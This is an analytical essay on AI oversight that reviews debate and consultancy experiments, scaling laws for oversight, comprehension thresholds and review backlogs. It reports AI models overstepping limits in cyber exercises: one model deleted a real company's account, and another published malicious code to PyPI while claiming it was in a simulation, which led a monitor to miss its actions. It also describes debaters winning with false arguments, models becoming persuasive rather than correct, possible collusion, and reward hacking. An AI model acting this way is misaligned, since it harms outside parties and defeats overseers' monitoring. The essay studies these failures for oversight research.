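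After the debates, the number of participants who answered correctly rose from 38 of 92 (41.3%) to 53 (57.61%; p = .028). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and only four switched from right to wrong. If the debates had confused people into guessing, about 19 of the 38 who started out right would have ended up wrong, so this is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the right answer.

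Debate raised participants' accuracy only to 57.61%, which is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing, given how few participants there were. Accuracy started low partly because about half of the participants held a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44.4%, while that of participants with a true general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

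Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which went from 51.25% to 48.75% among 80 participants, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people could apply what they had learned from a debate to a related question. Another 89 participants read a debate about one point, then answered a question about a different point on the same subject. For example, a participant might read about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.56% on the first question and 58.43% on the second, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests).

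The results don't establish that the benefit transfers. The paper concludes that it does because 58.43% is so close to the 57.61% in the main test, but the uncertainty in the comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The results are therefore also compatible with people having learned nothing they could use elsewhere.

Several judges did better than one. Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. Accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Other participants discussed the question in a chat room after the debate, but this did not make them more accurate. If a company uses debate to check AI outputs, it should probably collect several independent verdicts before the judges discuss the question.

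### When people already have strong opinions

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people had already taken sides. They asked 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims, such as that homemade masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask them questions.

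| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues found that debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges but only 4.7 for sceptics. Rahman and colleagues base their claim that debate helped mainstream judges most on this comparison with consultancy. Debate's 4.7-point advantage among sceptics could be due to chance (the text gives p = 0.2, although the caption of a figure gives p < 0.01).

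The consultancy results show that a single AI adviser can easily mislead people. In the 140 sessions where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge finished with the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Having a second AI argue the other side seems to protect people from this. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

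None of these judges lacked the skills to check an answer if given all the evidence. Researchers at New York University tried to test judges who did lack them by asking people who couldn't program what a piece of code would output. They ran two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies, and then dropped the project. The AI systems, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, argued too weakly for wrong answers on easy questions, and on harder questions they made too many mistakes whichever side they argued.

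The researchers did not count this as evidence against debate. Their judges did well even with a single adviser, so the experiment never produced the persuasive, dishonest expert that debate is meant to defeat. Today's models are far better at programming, so the experiment is worth repeating. So far, there is little direct evidence on whether debate helps people judge AI systems much more skilled than they are.

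### Trusting an AI that is usually right

Most consultancy experiments make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%, which is easy to beat. Real AI systems usually try to give the right answer. In what researchers call open consultancy, the AI picks its own answer. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge can score 75% by always agreeing, which makes open consultancy much harder to beat.

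In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested people against this standard. In their first study, 192 participants answered difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after talking to GPT-3.5. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Their final accuracy was 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by accepting the model's original answers.

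Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which is close to a one-round debate. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. But when the model's original answer was wrong, they were right more often than the other participants. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs to be replicated. It is still the most encouraging result in the paper, because evaluators matter most when the AI is wrong.

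People may not be able to keep overcoming wrong answers as models improve. Participants overcame a wrong answer from the model 72 times. In 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer when they asked it. In 40 others, they got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. A more capable model would contradict itself less often, and one trying to deceive them would take care not to.

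In the second study, 106 people each answered 48 questions. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73%, and the group without them scored 74%. Ten people who researched the questions with no AI help scored 73%.

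People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. A bonus of $15 for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants took support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. A wrong answer often contains many true statements, so a person who checks most of them may become more convinced of the wrong conclusion. The participants did research rather than judge a debate, but a debate judge who knows which answer the AI prefers could make the same mistake.

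Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a promising 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that some of the benefit came from participants simply giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the model's.

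An invented example shows why that strategy would stop being useful as models improve. Suppose a person knows 20% of the answers, and the model gets 70% right both on the questions she can answer and on the ones she can't. If she answers what she knows and defers on the rest, the pair will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76%, six points more than the model alone, even though she hasn't evaluated any arguments. With a model that gets 95% right, they will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 96%, so she adds only one point.

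A study can therefore find that people and AI do better together without showing that people can supervise the AI. To show that people can supervise it, researchers need to report separately how often judges reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, as testers do when they plant errors to calculate d′.

### When the judge is another AI

People can't judge millions of debates, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. A smaller, trusted model might judge arguments between larger ones. Whether this works seems to depend on the judge doing some checking of its own.

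Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems whose answers a computer could confirm. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and defended it, and the weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic.

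The main measure was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by accepting everything. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the study by Elasky and colleagues, also reports how often the judge did any checking of its own when it reached the correct verdict.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, under consultancy | Judge checked, under debate |
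|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In one successful debate, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branches had a given total size. The program's test for impossible requests was too lenient. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. In the debate, a critic pointed out that a tree with n points must have a total of at least 2n − 1, so a tree with three points can't have a total of 3. The judge derived the rule for itself, tried that case and rejected the program.

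In one failure, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge drew up a table of checks and wrote that the program treated 0 as a special case, though the program contained no such instruction. The judge then dismissed the objection with high confidence. It had the information it needed to reach the right verdict but did not check its claim against the program.

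Debate also failed when the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. With only five pairs, the researchers couldn't separate these two causes or rule out the models' general ability as the explanation. An earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako with small models also found no meaningful benefit from debate. For the larger Qwen pair, the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt.

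Where debate helped, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. At least for problems like these, a developer could therefore get much the same protection by asking for one independent critique instead of a full debate.

Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.4%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. In panels made up of copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer switched to the majority's answer more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer did. Panels that mixed different models and personas did better.

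Developers can also use debate to train models. Arnesen and colleagues found that training models to win debates against themselves made judges more accurate. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which debate training led to less reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) than ordinary training on AI feedback. In other work they cite, debaters trained on mathematics became more accurate but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. If a judge keeps making the same kind of mistake, debaters may learn to win with false arguments.

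### How oversight fails as the gap in ability grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how far ahead of its overseer an AI system can be before oversight stops working. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. The gap between two ratings gives each player's chance of winning:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

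Here the gap is the other player's rating minus the overseer's. If the overseer is rated 1,200 and the AI system is rated 1,600, the gap is 400 and the overseer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9.1%. That chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 24% when the gap is 200, and about 1% when the gap is 800.

These figures use ratings for the particular game, and a model with a 400-point lead in general ability may have a larger or smaller lead in that game. If each point of general ability added half a point in the game, a 400-point general lead would be a 200-point lead in the game, and the overseer would win 24% of the time. Engels and colleagues therefore had many models play both roles in four games, and measured how skill in each role rose with general ability.

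They then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Smaller gaps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. If four independent checks each succeed 90% of the time, all four succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The table gives the estimated success rates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of checks for each game.

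| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate of the games, but a judge who guesses at random is right 50% of the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. By this estimate, a judge 400 points behind learns almost nothing from a debate. As the gap grows beyond 400 points, the success rates fall further, and debate settles at about 50%.

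The same experiment had a more hopeful result. On most of the question sets, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning with false arguments. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions did not get harder. A stronger judge might have known more of the answers without being better at evaluating arguments.

The estimates also depend on simple games, on models that deceived only because researchers told them to, and on popularity ratings from a public website as the measure of general ability. This makes them a poor guide to the exact point at which oversight would fail. They also don't account for debaters who cooperate. Debate protects the judge only if each side tries to expose the other, and two advanced systems might find it easier to agree on a false story.

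### Does a correct verdict show understanding?

When Bob beats Alice, the judge knows that 91 isn't prime and that Alice's total must be wrong. The judge couldn't list the primes up to 128 herself, and she hasn't confirmed that there are 31. She believes Bob mainly because Alice had every reason to attack his answer but had no better one.

Irving and colleagues worry, among other things, that people may not understand the debates. They imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference. Stated in technical language, it might be that if each thing of one kind has exactly one partner, and there is only one thing of that kind, then there is only one partner. The judge can see that this follows without knowing what the things are. If the debaters have done their job, she can reach the right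 verdict on the whole proof while understanding almost none of it.

A judge may reach the correct verdict without understanding the point in dispute. In Elasky and colleagues' study, gpt-oss-20B did no checking of its own in 69% of the debates it judged correctly. Someone who saw only those verdicts could not have known this. There is much stronger evidence that the judge in the tree debate understood, because it derived the rule and tried it on a new case. But even that judge had accepted the program until the critic told it where to look.

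Showing that an argument is bad doesn't always show that its answer is wrong, either. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the correct answer through steps that made no sense. If a critic pointed this out, a judge who followed the critic would reject a correct answer, despite understanding the argument better than someone who accepted it.

Debate experiments rarely test the abilities that a comprehension threshold would require. In these experiments, a critic is responsible for finding errors, and the judge then gives a verdict. Carro and colleagues came closest to testing comprehension when they asked people a question about a related point, and the answers were not significantly better than chance.

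A fuller test would have the judge work without the debaters after the verdict. The judge would explain why the losing answer was wrong, say whether the verdict would change if one fact were different, and look for a similar error in a new piece of work. Researchers could give the same tasks to people who had read only the AI's answer, to measure how much the judge had learned from the debate. They would also need to include cases where both debaters missed an error, since two copies of the same model are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge.

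A rule that required only verification could count debate as evidence, though weaker than a formal proof. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty step even if no one has noticed it, but a debate judge usually depends on an opponent to find it. A developer that wanted to rely on debate would first have to measure how often its own judges accept wrong answers to problems with known solutions. Even judges who were always right would not satisfy a rule that required comprehension, because they could pick the right answer without understanding it.

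## Is a system that people cannot understand more dangerous?

A comprehension threshold assumes that a system becomes more dangerous when people stop understanding it. This is only partly true. How much harm a system can do depends mainly on its abilities and on what it can reach. Understanding affects whether anyone notices the harm in time. There are real cases of every combination:

| | People understand it | People do not understand it |
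|---|---|---|
| Little danger | A program that plays noughts and crosses | A program that plays Go better than any person |
| Serious danger | Claude Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during an exercise | Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software on a public site |

The noughts-and-crosses example comes from *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019), which also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without any human games. AlphaGo Zero chooses its moves with a neural network, and nobody can read the network's millions of numbers as a strategy. But it can only place stones on a board, so the worst a bad move can do is lose the game. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs in the same cell of the table.

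These four cases show that opacity and danger are separate properties, but they are too few to show how often the two occur together. The two dangerous cases are more informative because Anthropic has studied both in detail.

### Two attacks, one of them still unexplained

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

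All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model has to break into a target computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left it connected. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products.

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions, it found a real company with almost the same name. It downloaded the users' email addresses, read their data and deleted an account. In its written reasoning, it plainly described the users as real, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the company's website.

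Anthropic's researchers tested this explanation by replaying the transcript with changes. They correctly expected that more evidence that the company was real would make no difference. The model continued to engage with the company's website in about 67% of replays with that evidence, compared with 69% without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless browsing, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. The researchers understood this attack reasonably well, since they could explain what the model did, identify its mistake and predict what a change would do.

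Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a different fictional company when it read that someone there regularly installed a Python package that did not yet exist. It published malicious code under that name on PyPI, the site from which most Python software is installed. Registering there required an email address and a phone number, which it spent most of the session trying to get. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a company's live database.

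Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly judged the evidence to be real only about 1% of the time.

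The researchers also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays, and in about 88% when the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. But it went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. The original plan stopped only when a line in the output stated that the host was live on the public internet. Anyone who relied on the July explanation would have expected the added evidence to stop the attack too.

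Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, but it has not found a single root cause and does not fully understand why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other models. One likely contributor is the lack of training on tasks that reward a model for accepting that something is impossible. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 on such tasks, but released a version trained without them, which its employees found more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake.

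Greater capability does not explain the difference either. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while Mythos 5.1, a newer and more capable model, did so in 33%. These rates may not carry over to real systems, partly because the newer model took such actions only when its output correctly described its surroundings as simulated. Still, the rates are evidence against the idea that each more capable generation must be more dangerous.

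### Does losing understanding hide the harm?

The case for treating opacity as a danger is that any powerful system will sometimes do harm, and people can stop only the harm they notice. If noticing harm depends on understanding the system, people will miss more of it as their understanding declines.

However, people can prevent some harm without noticing it. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet. Cutting them off would have required no understanding of the models. Isolation is also why the Go program is safe.

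People can also detect harm without understanding its cause. Anthropic has since built monitors for attempts to leave a test environment, and they reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents. For the Mythos 5 attack, one monitor read the model's reasoning as well as the instructions, actions and results. It flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's claims about a simulation led it to treat them as having no real consequences. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

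In another of the incidents, an internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably have missed this attack if the model had not described the harm in its reasoning. A model's explanation can either reveal harm or hide it, so evaluators need some way to check the explanation against what the model did.

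The argument is much stronger for harms that nobody expects. Anthropic could build an alarm for escapes because it knew by then what an escape looked like. Before these incidents, it had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved using only the permitted targets. Someone who understands what a model is doing may recognise a new kind of harm without a specific test for it. Losing that understanding therefore matters most when capable systems have broad access and work on unfamiliar tasks.

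But a record that people can understand protects them only if someone reads it. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Opus 4.7's reasoning would have worried almost anyone who read it. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August, after an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it.

### Must advanced AI become incomprehensible?

Yampolskiy argues that people cannot understand every decision a sufficiently advanced AI makes. A neural network's decision can depend on billions of numbers. A complete explanation would be a copy of the network, which wouldn't help anyone understand the decision, and a shorter one must omit something. In his example, a lender's system considers 100 facts about an applicant but explains its decision with only the top two. The other 98 also affected the decision, which might have been different without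 them.

This is true, but Yampolskiy defines an explanation as 100% accurate, and most decisions don't require that much accuracy. An applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would have changed the result. The lender can find out by changing the income and running the system again, without explaining the other 99 facts. Evaluators need to know enough to make their judgement.

Yampolskiy uses the mathematics of file compression to show that some decisions have no shorter explanation. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits, but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one. For example, there are eight strings of three digits and only seven shorter ones. Therefore, no method can give every string its own shorter version.

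The mathematics is sound, but it does not show that the decisions people care about are among those that can't be shortened. An explanation can also leave out information that is irrelevant to the decision. Yampolskiy accepts that an AI system could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but he would discourage this because its decisions would be worse. Someone who wants a comprehension threshold could reasonably accept slightly worse decisions to be able to check them.

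Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical statements and explanations to proofs. He concludes that some decisions cannot be explained, because Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements cannot be proved within a given formal system. But a program that has reached a decision has carried out a finite calculation, and repeating that calculation proves that the program reached that decision. Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what the program did. The calculation may be far too long to read, which is the same problem of size as before.

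Gödel's theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from establishing what the program did. The calculation may be far too long to read, but that is the problem of size again.

Yampolskiy's remaining argument, that even a good explanation may be beyond the people who hear it, is harder to answer. Adults tell small children that a baby grows from a seed because an account of DNA would mean nothing to them, and a superintelligence might have to simplify just as much for adults. He predicts that people will be unable to understand ideas that require an IQ above 250. That number means little, because IQ scores rank people against each other and nobody has scored so high. People also get around the limits of memory by writing things down, using software and dividing up the work. But this helps only if someone can break the explanation into parts that people can follow, which may not be possible.

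The proofs that AI found in 2026 are evidence for both sides, since experts soon understood some of them but nobody has yet explained the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yampolskiy has shown that people may lose the ability to understand advanced AI, but he has not shown that this is inevitable.

His warning about the consequences is more convincing than his proof. If people get used to accepting answers without explanations, he writes, they won't be able to tell when the answers become wrong or manipulative. An AI system could also invent a believable explanation suited to its listener. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats Hibbard's related point that people who cannot understand an AI's thoughts cannot sort out conflicts between its interests and theirs.

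### How a developer could pass without being understood

A developer that has to pass a comprehension test might make its model's outputs more convincing instead of easier to understand. Wen and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on human approval can become more persuasive without being right more often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar problem in how such models use language. It compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly. After this training, more than 80% of the answers received the top rating, an increase of 48%. But in a test called Marketplace, the model used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with carefully chosen true statements). If a threshold relied on evaluators' ratings, this training could help a developer pass it while making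 the evaluators easier to mislead.

Planted-error tests are a better measure, but only if the developer keeps them out of training. Otherwise, the model might learn which kinds of error evaluators miss.

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier to check, but this may make the answers less accurate. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used a prover–verifier game, in which one model, the prover, solves maths problems and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is sometimes rewarded for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer, which forces the verifier to become harder to fool. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the resulting model got 60% of school maths problems right, while a model trained only to be correct got 80%. Kirchner and colleagues called this loss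 of accuracy the legibility tax.

Giving up some accuracy for legibility can be worthwhile if it helps evaluators catch enough errors. Suppose the more accurate model makes 20 errors per 100 answers and evaluators catch half of them, so 10 get through. The more legible model makes 40 errors per 100 answers, so evaluators would have to catch three-quarters of them to let only 10 through. If they caught fewer, more errors would get through under a rule that pushed developers towards legibility.

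Kim and Lee avoided most of the tax by dividing the work between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution to make it easier to check.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to do both | 22.3% |

The models were small and the problems were school maths, so the method may not work as well on harder tasks. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, though they noticed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The training also requires problems with known answers, which evaluators lack when a model is more capable than they are.

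Another difficulty for a comprehension threshold is that a translation might not show how the solver reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8% of translations did. That is enough for someone checking a sum, but an evaluator looking for signs of deception would be reading an account written by a different model.

A developer could also raise its score by choosing which outputs to test. Suppose evaluators catch 90% of the errors in routine work and 30% of those in difficult work. If 90% of the planted errors are in routine work, evaluators will catch 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of them and pass an 80% threshold. If half are in difficult work, they will catch only 60%. The developer could similarly raise its score by testing its best reviewers while others do the everyday reviewing.

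An outside tester could prevent much of this by choosing evaluators at random from those who do the job, and choosing outputs according to how much harm an error could cause. The tester should report results for difficult work separately, so that results for easy cases don't hide them. The tester should also include whole sequences of actions, because an evaluator who sees only one step of an attack might judge it harmless. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 partway through its attack, it defended its current step as harmless on the grounds that it was only registering a throwaway account.

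### When people understand the work but cannot keep up

Even evaluators who understand every output they read may not have time to read them all. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which AI triples the number of applications to an agency that approves products, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. If the agency used to make harmful approvals in 20 of 1,000 cases, it now makes them in 30 of 3,000. Harmful approvals have risen by half, although each decision is more reliable.

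A comprehension test would show no problem here, and might even show an improvement. Whether the agency is worse overall depends on what else it approved. If the extra applications included many valuable medicines, their benefits might outweigh the harm from ten more harmful approvals. Naito argues that in fields where errors can be severe or irreversible, the number of serious failures matters more than the rate.

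He expresses the limit on review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. A team with 240 hours can review 100 submissions that take two hours each. If submissions grow by 30%, the team needs 260 hours and has to skip some submissions or rush its reviews. If the load kept growing by 30% a year, doubling the team would delay the problem by only 2.6 years.

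That conclusion depends on growth continuing, and Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. But sudden increases do happen. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

Better AI may not reduce reviewers' workload. Naito points out that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, and that someone still has to check an AI reviewer's work if a person is accountable for the decision. He would limit how much each verified person can submit and how much work reviewers accept. In his simulations, these limits typically delayed overload by three years, but much of the benefit disappeared if applicants quickly learned to get around the rules.

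Naito's analysis covers fields where anyone can submit work. An AI company has more control over its own agents and could make them wait for review, although it would lose some of the speed it wanted from them.

Software security already has a backlog of this kind. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has used Claude to look for security flaws in widely used software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. It said the bottleneck was human capacity to validate the findings. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that some confirmed flaws were also waiting because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to handle them.

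By November, the total had reached 37,966. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes an analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
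| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Anthropic (2026) reports a higher figure on its own dashboard, with 629 of 5,087 disclosed flaws patched, or about 12%. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September. By either count, most of the reported flaws were still unpatched, though many had entered the ledger only in the previous two months.

Maintainers also have to spend time on reports that turn out to be wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed, he confirmed six as low severity and found that 19 were not security flaws. He evidently understood the reports well enough to reject them, but each one still took time.

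The backlog shows that AI can produce more work than people can deal with, even when they can understand each piece, but it doesn't prove widespread harm. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic's work and found that attackers were known to have used only two. Most of the danger also comes from the flaws themselves, which existed before Claude found them.

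A threshold can take this into account by measuring both the share of the work that evaluators review and the share of errors they catch in it. If they catch 90% of the errors in what they review but have time for only a fifth of the outputs, they catch 18% of all errors. More training would barely raise that figure, so they need more reviewers, better tools or fewer outputs.

### Requiring more understanding as capability rises

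Opacity is harmless in a Go program but can be serious in an AI agent with internet access, so it makes little sense to require the same understanding of both. Hubinger's 2023 proposal tied the required understanding to a model's capability. A developer could also tie it to the system's access and the harm it could do. The developer might require no explanation of a system that can only play games, but require people to check samples of a coding agent's work when the agent is confined to a closed environment. For an agent that can attack outside systems, the developer might have to show that evaluators can predict when the agent will stop, and that someone will see a warning in time to stop it.

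The developer would still need tests for specific harms. The Opus 4.7 attack was fairly easy to understand, so a comprehension test could have passed a model capable of breaking into a real company. A cybersecurity test measures that ability directly. A comprehension requirement would add a check on the developer's explanation of the model. For example, Anthropic could have asked its evaluators in July to predict how Mythos 5 would respond to stronger evidence that the internet was real. If they had relied on the model's own statements, they would probably have been wrong.

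This arrangement also partly addresses the complaint that comprehension thresholds would block useful systems merely because they are opaque. But the developer has to know how capable a model is before deciding how much understanding to require. If the model hides an ability, or the testers fail to draw it out, the requirement will be too loose.
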